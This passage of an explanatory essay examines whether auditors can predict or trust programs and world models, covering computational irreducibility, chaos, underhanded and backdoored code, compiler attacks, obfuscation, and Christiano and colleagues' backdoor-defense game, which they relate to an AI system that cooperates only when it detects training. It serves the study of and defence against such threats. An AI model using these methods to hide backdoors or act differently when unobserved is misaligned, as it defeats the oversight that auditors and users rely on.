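Here `run_for` runs a program on its own text for at most n³ steps, where n is the length of the text, and returns whether the program finished and what it answered. Because of this limit, `contrary_clock` always stops, unlike `contrary`. Suppose a program always gives the same answers as `contrary_clock` but takes fewer than n³ steps. If we run `contrary_clock` on that program's text, the program finishes within the limit and `contrary_clock` returns the opposite answer, so the two disagree. (If the program is faster only on long inputs, we can lengthen its text with comments.) Any program that always agrees with `contrary_clock` must therefore take at least n³ steps on some inputs. For a text of 100,000 characters, that is a quadrillion steps, or about 12 days at a billion steps per second.

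The theorem shows that such computations exist, but not which useful programs are among them. For most individual programs, mathematicians can't prove that there is no faster way to get the same result.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, makes a broader claim. He holds that many systems with simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do with much less work than it takes to follow them step by step. His best-known example is Rule 30, which repeatedly recolors a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes black if its left neighbor is black or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is black, but not if both are true. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

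```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random as far as anyone has computed it. This doesn't prove irreducibility, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a quicker way to compute the column's nth cell. His claim is also less precise than the time hierarchy theorem, because it doesn't specify how much work a method must save to count as a shortcut.

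Even if the details are irreducible, coarser features may be easy to predict. In Rule 30, the white cell just beyond either end of the pattern always turns black at the next step, so after t steps the pattern is exactly 2t + 1 cells wide. Anyone can therefore give the width of the millionth row without computing the rows before it. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld reported in 2004 that some apparently irreducible systems of this kind follow simpler, predictable rules when described more coarsely. Similarly, an auditor may be able to prove that the water level never goes above 9 without being able to predict it at every minute.

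### Chess

The rules of chess are short, complete and readable. Given any position and move, a beginner can work out the next position in seconds. By most standards the rules are an excellent world model, but knowing them isn't enough to play well. Nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many to examine. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, and found one in which the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, far longer than the rules would lead a reader to expect.

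Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle one enormous table could list the best move in each. To study how the difficulty grows, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein considered chess on n by n boards with correspondingly more pieces, and without the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. In 1981 they proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no method can decide this for every position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. This worst-case limit is proven, whereas the results about Bayesian networks depend on the unproven belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

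An auditor will therefore find it much easier to understand a world model's rules than to predict which action a good planner will choose. However, the outcome can be easier to predict than the actions. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can be confident about who will win without foreseeing any of the grandmaster's moves.

### Small differences in the starting value

A prediction can fail even when the calculation is cheap. The line below is a simple model of an animal population, where `x` is the population as a share of the largest possible one and each step is a year:

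```
x = 4 * x * (1 - x)
```

The table shows what happens from two starting values that differ by one millionth.

| Year | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 |

After 20 years, one population is near its maximum and the other has almost died out. The difference between them roughly doubles each year on average, so each additional correct digit in the starting value extends a useful forecast by three or four years. Forecasting a century ahead would take about 30 correct digits, and nobody can count animals that precisely.

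The value after n years in this model is sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the starting value. A reader can therefore calculate year 20 directly, so lack of computing power isn't what makes prediction hard. The difficulty is that the factor 2ⁿ magnifies any error in x₀, just as the step-by-step calculation does. Rounding errors grow in the same way. Python keeps about 16 digits, so after about 50 years its output has little to do with the exact value. By then, rewriting the line as `4 * x - 4 * x * x`, which is algebraically equivalent, will usually produce quite different numbers.

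Over the long run, the exact formula gives a population below a tenth of its maximum in about 20% of years, for almost every starting value. An auditor can therefore predict how often the modeled population will be that low, but not in which years.

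## Code written to deceive its reviewers

Unlike Antihydra and the population model, some programs are designed to mislead their reviewers. A deceptive author knows the program better than the reviewers do and may also know how they will check it. Such an author can install a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under a set of conditions, called the trigger, that the author chose.

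Statistics about accidental faults are a poor guide to planted ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of the accidental faults in a program, roughly as Basili and Selby's professionals did, and miss them independently. Together they miss only one in eight. But if an author hides a fault behind an assumption that all three share, they will probably all miss it, and a fourth reviewer who shares it will add little. Tests have a similar weakness. If an accidental fault affects one input in a thousand, 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. But a planted fault can be set to appear for only one value out of 2⁶⁴, and a computer that tries a billion values a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

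In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, Wheeler (2020) calls code "underhanded" if it looks harmless to human reviewers but is malicious. In one of his examples, an intruder tried to subvert the Linux kernel in 2003 by adding a backdoor to one copy of its source code. The developers noticed because that copy no longer matched the main one. In *Trojan Source Attacks*, a mailing-list discussion from 2021, Wheeler distinguishes obfuscated code, which is obviously hard to read, from underhanded code, which is "easy to understand WRONGLY". Readability can therefore help the attacker, because a reader who finds the code clear has little reason to trace its execution.

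### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, founded the Underhanded C Contest. Each round set a simple data-processing task, such as counting votes, and entrants had to write clear, straightforward C code that appeared to do the task but secretly did something else. Shorter and more readable entries generally earned more points, because hiding a fault in them is more impressive (Underhanded C Contest, 2015). Entries also earned more if the fault, once discovered, could pass for an honest mistake. Tricks that exploit human perception counted as much as technical ones.

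The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, helped design the 2015 task, which concerned nuclear disarmament. In the task's scenario, two countries agree to destroy warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that each warhead contains material such as plutonium. A full gamma-ray measurement would show this but also reveal design secrets. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the measurement with a reference pattern and reports only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison that generally worked but accepted a fake warhead under conditions the host country could arrange.

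*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 submissions. About a third exploited the assumption that a score not below a threshold must be at or above it. This assumption fails for the special value that computers use for undefined results, which is neither. Most of these entries missed the shortlist, partly because C programmers know to look for calculations that can produce this value. Other entries exploited less familiar assumptions.

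| What a reader would assume | How the assumption failed |
|---|---|
| Adding a positive number to a total increases it | The computer keeps a limited number of digits, so a small number can vanish into a very large total |
| A measurement ends after it starts | The times come from a clock that the host country might be able to change |
| Keeping a log does not affect the result | The logging code could alter a number used in the comparison |
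| A function works the same way every time | The program stopped comparing properly after repeated use |

Some of the faults depend on the measured object and others on features of the computer, such as its clock or number of processors. A reviewer who has only the text can't check the computer. Inspection experts told the organizers that they couldn't completely rule out tampering with the machines, because of who has physical custody of them.

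The winning entry, by Linus Åkesson, compares the measurements by a standard method in about 60 lines. Two of its files use the same name for a numeric type, but one takes the definition from the program itself and the other from C's standard library, and the two definitions differ. Each file is correct on its own, so a reader who checks them separately finds nothing wrong. But when one file passes measurements to the other, the receiving file misreads them, which makes some fakes look like real warheads. The list routines in Basili and Selby's experiment failed by accident in much the same way, because they counted elements in different ways.

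Åkesson explains in *Faking Fissile Material* that the programmer must be able to plausibly explain away the covert behavior as a bug. An auditor who finds such a fault may never learn whether it was deliberate, but still has to decide what to do about the program and perhaps about the programmer's other work.

The contest shows that a short, readable program can hide a serious backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss one. Craver doesn't report how many judges found each fault before reading the entrant's explanation. The judges also knew that every entry hid something, and ordinary reviewers rarely get such a warning. But the published entries are the best of a competition, so they are presumably harder to detect than most sabotage. The contest rewarded code that could pass visual inspection, and nobody reported how many of the faults routine testing would have caught.

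The judges distrusted needless complexity. One entry copied its data into an elaborate structure for a comparison that needed only a simple loop, and Craver called this "somewhat suspicious". An auditor can also ask programmers to justify every complication, though this would not have exposed the winning entry. The organization's announcement of the winner, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, noted that inspectors had ways to gain confidence in hardware, such as picking machines at random, but no standards for writing and reviewing arms-control software.

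### The programs between the text and the machine

A reviewer who understands a program's text perfectly still depends on other programs to display and run it. An editor displays the text, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and build scripts combine the result with libraries. A backdoor anywhere in this toolchain of compilers, libraries and scripts doesn't have to appear in the program's own source.

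In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson (2023) describe an attack they disclosed in 2021, in which invisible characters make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler follows. Schneier (2021) reports in *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* that many compilers, editors and code repositories gained defenses in the 99 days before the disclosure.

The best-known argument about compilers comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust* by Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of Unix. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing compiler has to translate each new version. A tampered compiler could add a secret password to the login program whenever it translates that program, and could add the tampering to every new compiler it translates. The source texts of both programs could then be clean, and recompiling them would not remove the backdoor. *Countering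 Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves, and that no amount of checking the source text will protect them. He added that he could have planted the attack in another program that handles programs, or even in the instructions built into a processor. A world model written in Python is exposed in the same way, because its text runs through an interpreter. Wheeler notes that using an interpreter only changes where an attacker would strike.

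Thompson's conclusion is too pessimistic, because his attack assumes that only one compiler is available. Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, uses a second one. It needs the suspect compiler A, the source text s that A supposedly came from, and a compiler T that the tester trusts. Let c(s, X) stand for the result of translating s with compiler X. An honest A should reproduce itself, so that c(s, A) = A, but a tampered compiler can also pass this check. The tester therefore translates s with T, which gives a new compiler c(s, T). Its machine instructions will normally differ from A's, because a different compiler produced them, but it should do the same job. The tester then uses this new compiler to translate s again, and checks whether the result is identical to A, bit for bit:

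c(s, c(s, T)) = A

If s accurately describes A, the new compiler and A translate s in the same way, so the files match. If A contains something that is not in s, the files differ. A never runs during these two translations, so it cannot affect them.

T can be slow, and can even contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect this result. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways to escape detection. Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a T written by someone else, ideally before A existed, and by running it on a different kind of machine. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adds a formal proof and applies the test to several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

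The comparison works only if a compiler always produces the same file from the same inputs. Many don't, for example because they write the current time into the file. Programmers who work on reproducible builds remove such differences from ordinary software too, so that several organizations can compile the same source independently and compare the results. If one of them has a tampered toolchain, its file will differ from the others, but if they all use the same tampered compiler, the files will match and only a test like Wheeler's would reveal the problem.

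Comparing a distributed program with a copy rebuilt from source is a useful check only if the rebuild starts from the text that people reviewed. In March 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library. The backdoor relied on a build script that was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so anyone who rebuilt the library from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions, and the project later released a clean one.

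Both defenses establish only that the running program corresponds to its source, so Åkesson's entry would pass both. As Wheeler stresses, if the source contains a backdoor, the running program will contain it too.

### Special cases that readers can see but not reach

A reader may find a special case in the text and still be unable to work out which inputs trigger it. Suppose a tank model contains a rule to ignore high water whenever a maintenance code divides a certain 600-digit number exactly, and the code is neither 1 nor the number itself. The rule is easy to understand, and a computer can check any given code almost instantly. But if the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, only those primes will work as codes, and no known method could find them on existing computers in a useful amount of time. The author knows the primes, having chosen them to make the number.

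Multiplying large primes is thought to be a one-way function, one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them. With such a function, an author can write a rule whose every step is clear, even though a reader can't feasibly work out when the rule applies.

In this example the auditor doesn't need the answer. A tank has no use for such a rule, so the auditor can insist that it be removed or have the system check each maintenance code as it arrives. The decision is harder when a program has a legitimate reason to recognize a secret. For example, a login program has to accept a password that reviewers can't work out from its text, and a backdoor can look the same.

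### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

The rule about maintenance codes is at least visible. An author might prefer to rewrite the whole program so that nobody can tell whether it has a special case. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite any program so that it behaves the same, but nobody could efficiently learn anything from the new text that they couldn't learn by running the program.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program's text reveal nothing beyond what running the program reveals. A simplified version of their argument uses a program that contains two long random passwords and a secret. Given the first password, it returns the second. Given the text of another program, it runs that program on the first password and reveals the secret if the output is the second password.

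Someone who has the text of this program, however thoroughly scrambled, can enter that text into the program itself. The program will run the scrambled copy on the first password, get the second one back and reveal the secret. Someone who can run the program but doesn't have its text would have to guess a password, which is hopeless if the passwords are long enough. Any text of this program therefore reveals something that running it doesn't.

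An auditor can't take much comfort from this theorem, because its proof uses a program specially built to reveal its own secret, and most programs aren't built that way. The theorem leaves open whether a particular program can be obfuscated well enough to hide a backdoor. Barak and colleagues also defined a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart in a reasonable time. Such obfuscation can still hide a secret written in a program's text if another program of the same size behaves identically without containing the secret. If the first program's obfuscated version revealed the secret, it could be told apart from the second's. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems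 are as hard as they seem.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

These results concern what a program's text reveals in general. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study whether an auditor who has a program's complete text can recognize a backdoor's trigger when it arrives as an input. They model this as a game about programs that answer 0 or 1.

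1. The attacker chooses an honest program f from some class, such as decision trees of limited size, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered program f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs, weighted by their probability.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to decide which.

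A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

The attacker may not choose the trigger, and must choose f before the trigger is drawn. Without this restriction, the defender's task could be impossible. For example, suppose each program answers 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that answers 1 only at the trigger, and an f* that answers 1 only at some other random input. The "backdoor" would then remove an exception from the honest program, and either program could equally be the original, so no strategy would do better than guessing.

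The defender gets an actual input because finding a backdoor from the model alone is too hard. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a machine learning model so that nobody can detect it in a reasonable time from the model's complete description alone. An auditor who approves a model once, before use, faces this problem. A monitor that checks each input during use has an easier task, as with the maintenance codes.

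### Where the defender can win

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

Here Θ omits constant factors, and d is the VC dimension of the class, which measures how varied its programs are. Specifically, d is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a program that produces each possible pattern of answers.

The defender collects a limited number of examples of the given program's answers, learns from them what a typical program in the class would answer on the suspect input, and compares that prediction with the actual answer. Because f* almost always agrees with f, the examples rarely include a corrupted answer. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the program's answer. If d is 10 and the attacker may change one answer in a thousand,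 the strategy fails at most about 15% of the time, and that bound falls to about 0.015% if the attacker may change only one in a million. Although a rarer backdoor is harder to find by testing, it is easier to catch in this game because the attacker has to choose a more unusual program to produce it.

This general strategy takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that computers can efficiently learn from examples. Some classes that are hard to learn are also defendable, and reading a function's description can make the defense possible. Christiano and colleagues give an example they call somewhat contrived, in which each function has random-looking answers and one exception written openly in its description. No fast method can learn these functions from examples, but a defender who can read the description only has to check whether the current input is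 the listed exception.

Decision trees are a more natural case. Suppose each yes-or-no question is equally likely to go either way, the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁵⁰. The trigger follows one path through the honest tree and another through the altered tree, and the trees give different answers on every input that follows both paths. If the paths had 19 and 20 questions, at least one random input in 2³⁹ would follow both, which is far more than the attacker is allowed. The two paths must therefore have at least 50 questions between them.

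A random trigger has less than a 0.1% chance of passing through 20 or more questions in the honest tree, because each endpoint that deep receives at most one random input in 2²⁰ and there are only 1,000 endpoints. The trigger must then pass through more than 30 questions in the altered tree, while fewer than one random input in a million goes that deep in an honest tree of this size. So the defender only has to count the questions that the current input passes through, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

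The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which isn't true of real inputs. A tank model may need a long chain of conditions to detect a rare emergency, and a monitor that counts conditions could flag the emergency along with any trigger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other simple classes and perhaps for other distributions, but they haven't proved it.

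Counting questions works because the structure of a tree shows how unusual an input is. Other notations can conceal this. Thomas Read found an example with two logical formulas that disagree on only one combination of their n inputs. When the inputs are random, every operation in his altered formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so no part looks like a rarely used special case. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. A reviewer might find the backdoor at once in the rewritten version and miss it in the original, though the two behave identically. Nobody knows whether there is a fast defense for logical formulas in general.

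### Where the defender cannot win

Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defense exists for Boolean circuits, which combine simple logical operations without the restrictions of a tree or formula, if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist. The result covers circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Under these assumptions, a defender with reasonable computing time can do only negligibly better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger.

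In the proof, the honest program gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. Cryptographers can make an incomplete key that works for every input except one. The altered program contains such a key and gives the wrong answer on the excluded input, so it differs from the honest program on one of 2ⁿ inputs. Obfuscation keeps the defender from telling whether a program contains the complete key or an incomplete one, and without the complete key, nobody can tell whether the answer on the excluded input is right.

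A defender with unlimited computing time would still win, because the general strategy also works for circuits. The obstacle is computing time, as it was for large Bayesian networks, but here an attacker has deliberately made the computation slow. The theorem doesn't apply if either assumption is false, and neither has been proved, though most cryptographers accept that one-way functions exist.

A world model in unrestricted Python can contain any such circuit, so the theorem covers it in principle. But an obfuscated circuit doesn't look like a set of rules about a water tank. An auditor who insists on text that people can follow, with a reason for each rule, could reject it without finding the backdoor. The theorem leaves open how well a backdoor can hide in text that has to stay readable. Åkesson's 60 lines and Read's formula are more relevant to that question, but neither comes with a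 proof that it is hard to detect. The auditor's requirement protects less well if an otherwise readable model contains a large block of learned numbers, since nobody expects to understand those one by one.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for the danger that an AI system might learn to cooperate when it finds signs of being in training and stop cooperating when it doesn't. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because no random draw determines when such a system misbehaves, and because a defense that learns a fresh copy might learn the same fault, since a similar process produced it originally. They have more hope for defenses that examine how a program arrives at its answer, as the method for decision trees does.

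They also note that the defender in the circuit game would easily detect the trigger if given the complete key that the attacker used to build the program. Developers of an AI system have a comparable advantage over an outsider, because they have its training data and can observe the whole training process. An auditor of a world model could similarly ask for the data, the earlier versions and a record of who changed each rule.

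## Whether the names in a symbolic model mean what they say

A name can mislead an auditor even when nobody intends to deceive. A rule about a variable called `rain` may be short and need little computation, but the variable may still track something other than rain.

### The same model without its labels

In the small wet-pavement network, the probability of rain given a wet pavement was 0.36. Suppose someone renames rain `x17` and wet pavement `k9`. The arrows and tables stay as they were, and so does the answer:

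P(x17 | k9) ≈ 0.36

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this fact to dispute the common view that models made of logic, probabilities or causal diagrams are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. He points out that the mathematics of Pearl's diagram never uses the words "season", "rain", "sprinkler" or "slippery pavement". The same diagram could describe a person's sleep. The season would influence room temperature and exercise, both of these would influence sleep quality, and sleep quality would influence the next day's productivity. If the labels were random strings, the diagram would have the same content but look much harder to interpret.

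Mathematically, a node's label is therefore no evidence that the node tracks the thing it is named after. A programmer can label a column of sprinkler readings `rain`, and the program will run just as well. Tracing the code can expose a misleading function name, such as `twice` in Hansen's experiment, but not a mislabeled column, because that mistake is in how the numbers relate to the weather.

Wentworth accepts that causal diagrams were never meant to connect words to things, but holds that this connection is exactly what interpretability is about. When researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they have learned what the neuron corresponds to in the world. The equivalent for a diagram would be to cover the label "tree" and work out from the rest of the system what the node stands for. Wentworth claims that people are no better at this for diagrams than for neural networks,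 and considers it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because their units have no labels that could mislead people into thinking they know what the units mean.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as `UNDERSTAND` and `GOAL`. A researcher who calls a program's main loop `UNDERSTAND` has assumed what needed proving, and is likely to be the person most misled. McDermott advised calling the loop `G0034` and then trying to convince somebody that `G0034` carries out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted making the mistakes he ridiculed.

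Such words were common in the field. Simon, in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, observed that AI researchers probably used terms like "thinking" and "understanding" more freely than experimental psychologists did. McDermott called the habit "wishful mnemonics", and *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later included it in a list of fallacies about AI.

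McDermott worried about names for what a program achieves, such as `UNDERSTAND`. A skeptic can test that name by giving the program something to understand. Wentworth's argument is about names for things outside the program, and to test those a skeptic also has to examine the things they name.

### What a reader can learn without names

Many readers of Wentworth's post replied that names were not the main reason they found symbolic models clearer. In the renamed pavement network, a reader can still see which variables influence which. One commenter gave the example of recognizing a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, in an unlabeled program. A programmer could replace that part with a tested library routine without knowing what the signal represents. Another commenter distinguished how a model's parts produce its output from what they correspond to in the world, and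 thought that symbolic models had a clear advantage only on the first question.

According to a further reply, people would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known inference method on an enormous Bayesian network, even if the Bayesian network itself was unreadable, whereas anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly knows this from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, but added that a Bayesian network apart from its inference program has much the same structure as a neural network.

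Designers can also restrict a learning program to parts that already have a meaning. In 2019 Feras Saad and colleagues published a system that describes how a quantity changes over time by combining components for patterns such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle or an abrupt change. A reader can examine the resulting programs to judge whether the data are likely to be periodic. This works whatever the components are called, because each component's mathematics determines the pattern it describes. The mathematics doesn't show where the data came from, such as a water tank or a stock exchange.

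In hand-written models, the names usually have a known origin. The value of `season` may come from a calendar, and the value of `sprinkler` from a sensor on the sprinkler's valve. Each name records a connection that somebody made on purpose. That is evidence about meaning, but it comes from the designer and not from the model, so its strength depends on how careful the designer was and whether anyone has changed the connection since. Wentworth replied that variables in large hand-written programs drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. For example, if a technician replaces a sensor that reports liters with one that reports gallons, a variable called `liters` will hold a number of gallons.

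Wentworth agreed that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates the model. But he thought a fair comparison has to include machine-generated models, because nobody could hand-write a symbolic model that does everything large neural networks do.

The two sides also used the word "interpretable" differently. One commenter described a simple program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn, so the commenter called it interpretable but unreliable. Wentworth would call it uninterpretable, at least as a tree detector, because anyone who interprets it as one is mistaken. The commenter's usage suits an auditor better because it counts a program as interpretable when a reader can foresee its failures from the text. But this requires the rule's inputs to be as easy to understand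 as green pixels. If the rule were "if `x17` is above 0.6, report a tree", the reader would have to find out what `x17` measures before predicting whether the program would fail in autumn.

### Five parameters and five thousand

One commenter agreed with Wentworth's post but found its title too strong. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the program may still technically be easier to understand, but nobody understands either. The commenter thought it more defensible to say that systems built from logic or probability can also become giant inscrutable messes.

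The amended claim is hard to dispute, and it fits Lipton's view that size matters more than notation. It shifts the disagreement to how much smaller a symbolic model can be for the same task. Another commenter expected it to be much smaller only when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn. In other cases, this commenter expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks.

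A probabilistic programming researcher gave examples of large symbolic models that people manage to use and maintain, including the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image; and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand fully, but the researcher considered them far easier to interpret than neural models. They are good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. However, people built these programs piece by piece, choosing the names and divisions as they went, and the programs cover subjects that scientists had already worked out. The researcher conceded that automatic methods were a long way from writing anything comparable.

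Automatic methods also have to supply the names. Several people in the discussion pointed out that nobody has time to label a billion nodes. Language models have since reduced this problem because they can name a program's variables as they write it, as in Khan's survival game. But such a name is only a hypothesis about what the variable stands for. A wrong name will usually sound as natural as a right one, and readers may trust it more than `x17`.

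Even perfect labels might not help much in the largest models. One commenter supposed that people had to close a gap of 1,000 units of understanding before they could trust a very large model with critical decisions, and guessed that converting it from a neural network to a fully and accurately labeled Bayesian network would close between 1 and 5 of them. No one has measured this, but the reasoning is sound, because a reader with a billion clear paragraphs still can't keep track of how they affect one another.

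### Whether the difficulty comes from the domain

A trained neural network consists mostly of matrices, large blocks of numbers that are adjusted during training. On LessWrong, a forum whose subjects include AI risk, people often blamed these "giant inscrutable matrices" for making AI hard to understand. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), 1a3orn argued that the difficulty comes instead from the part of the world the model has learned about. A model that can predict all kinds of human writing has to represent something of everything people write about, including things that never happened. 1a3orn expected that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret at first.

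1a3orn also doubted that anyone could build general intelligence without huge numbers of simple, connected units. Brains consist of such units, and once programmers learned to train neural networks, the networks soon overtook specialized programs for translation, speech and images that had taken engineers many years to write. Matrices are relatively convenient among such systems because researchers can copy them and read every number. The neurons in a brain fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can take a lot of work.

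By studying the matrices, researchers had already found neurons that respond to subjects as abstract as Catholicism and edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn compared the situation to astronomy around 1600, when Tycho Brahe's long tables of observations might have looked hopeless to a student but allowed Kepler to discover the laws of planetary motion.

One commenter shared 1a3orn's doubts about alternatives but thought the post made neural networks sound too orderly. Neural networks are confusing in their own ways. One example is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts, so no single label fits it. 1a3orn admitted having written too little about such difficulties.

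Thomas Read's logical formula supports the commenter, because its backdoor was much easier to see after rewriting. Two accurate descriptions of one domain can differ greatly in clarity, so the domain can't explain all of the difficulty, though it may still set a minimum level of difficulty. Cole Wyeth's 2025 post *Glass box learners want to be black box* cites a theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. The theorem sets a minimum length for such a predictor, but two predictors of the same length may differ greatly in how well they are organized.

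Several critics of 1a3orn proposed organizing neural networks better by dividing them into modules with narrow connections. An auditor would then know where to look for a certain kind of information and could inspect what passes between modules. 1a3orn supported this, and thought an agent would probably be easier to interpret if its world model and its method of evaluating outcomes were separate and did not share training signals. But he expected limits to how far designers could take this approach.

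Another critic argued that successful interpretability would undermine 1a3orn's position, because if researchers can translate a neural network into readable rules, then those rules exist and people could have written them directly. 1a3orn answered that a readable version may exist without being feasible to find. For example, mathematicians can apparently convert any network of a common type into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. But the tree may be enormous, and a program that searched for it among all possible trees might run for billions of years without finding it. A later reply pointed to chess, where programmers wrote rules for judging positions by hand and got reasonable results until neural networks did better. Hand-written rules therefore worked in at least one difficult domain, but chess has a small board and fixed rules, unlike the world that a language model describes.

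### A readable learning algorithm and unreadable knowledge

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, raised the question again in August 2025. He was responding to a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, about the billions of inscrutable numbers in models such as GPT-3. He asked what the alternative would have been. An intelligent program must know, for example, that tires are usually black, and either people write this fact into the source code or the program learns it.

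If people write into the program that tires are black, they also have to write that muddy tires don't look black and that some tires are other colors, and then do the same for everything else. The code would become too long for anyone to follow. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to write down common sense in this way. If the program learns the fact instead, the source code contains only a learning algorithm. That algorithm may be short and clear, but Byrnes points out that GPT-3's was too. Storing the knowledge in a causal diagram with 175 billion arrows wouldn't help either, because an auditor would learn nothing useful from reading that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with a weight of 0.034.

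The difference between a learning algorithm and what it learns also appears in very small programs. A few lines of code can count how often each of 1,000 sensor readings follows each of the others and itself, but the resulting table has a million entries. A reader who understands the code knows what every entry means, whereas no one knows what most of the weights in a neural network mean. But the code doesn't contain the entries, and a reader can know what each one means without knowing which are surprising or what they imply together.

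Some people who replied to Byrnes had hoped for something similar, in which the learning algorithm would store each concept in a known format and use it in a known way, even with a billion concepts. Others would accept an unreadable world model as long as people could read the agent's goals and its method of choosing actions. One person pointed out that older research on AI agents had often assumed this separation between knowledge and decision-making, and that large language models don't have it because training mixes the two in one network.

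Names would still matter even with this separation, because designers who want an agent to keep people healthy have to write that goal in terms of what the world model contains. The model may have no variable for health, or it may have one that matches people's idea of health in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposed defining goals through the model's own abstract concepts. This requires at least those concepts to be labeled correctly, though nobody would have to understand the rest of the model.

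Wyeth argued a few months before Byrnes that even a short and elegant algorithm for intelligence would probably learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons comes from compression. A fully compressed file has no visible pattern left, so someone without the right program to unpack it can't tell it from random data. If learning is a kind of compression, a very knowledgeable system might also look random from outside. Wyeth presents this as intuitive speculation. The argument is strongest for a system that stores its knowledge as compactly as possible, and designers could choose a longer and better organized form if they accepted greater storage use or worse performance. His conclusion about safety is more secure. An elegant starting algorithm doesn't make the resulting system safe, so designers have to build safety in by some other means.

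### How to test a label

A label in a symbolic model is a claim about the world, so an auditor can check whether it is true. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of neural networks to be causal and falsifiable. Such explanations describe what produces what, and some possible observation would prove them wrong. Labels can meet the same standard.

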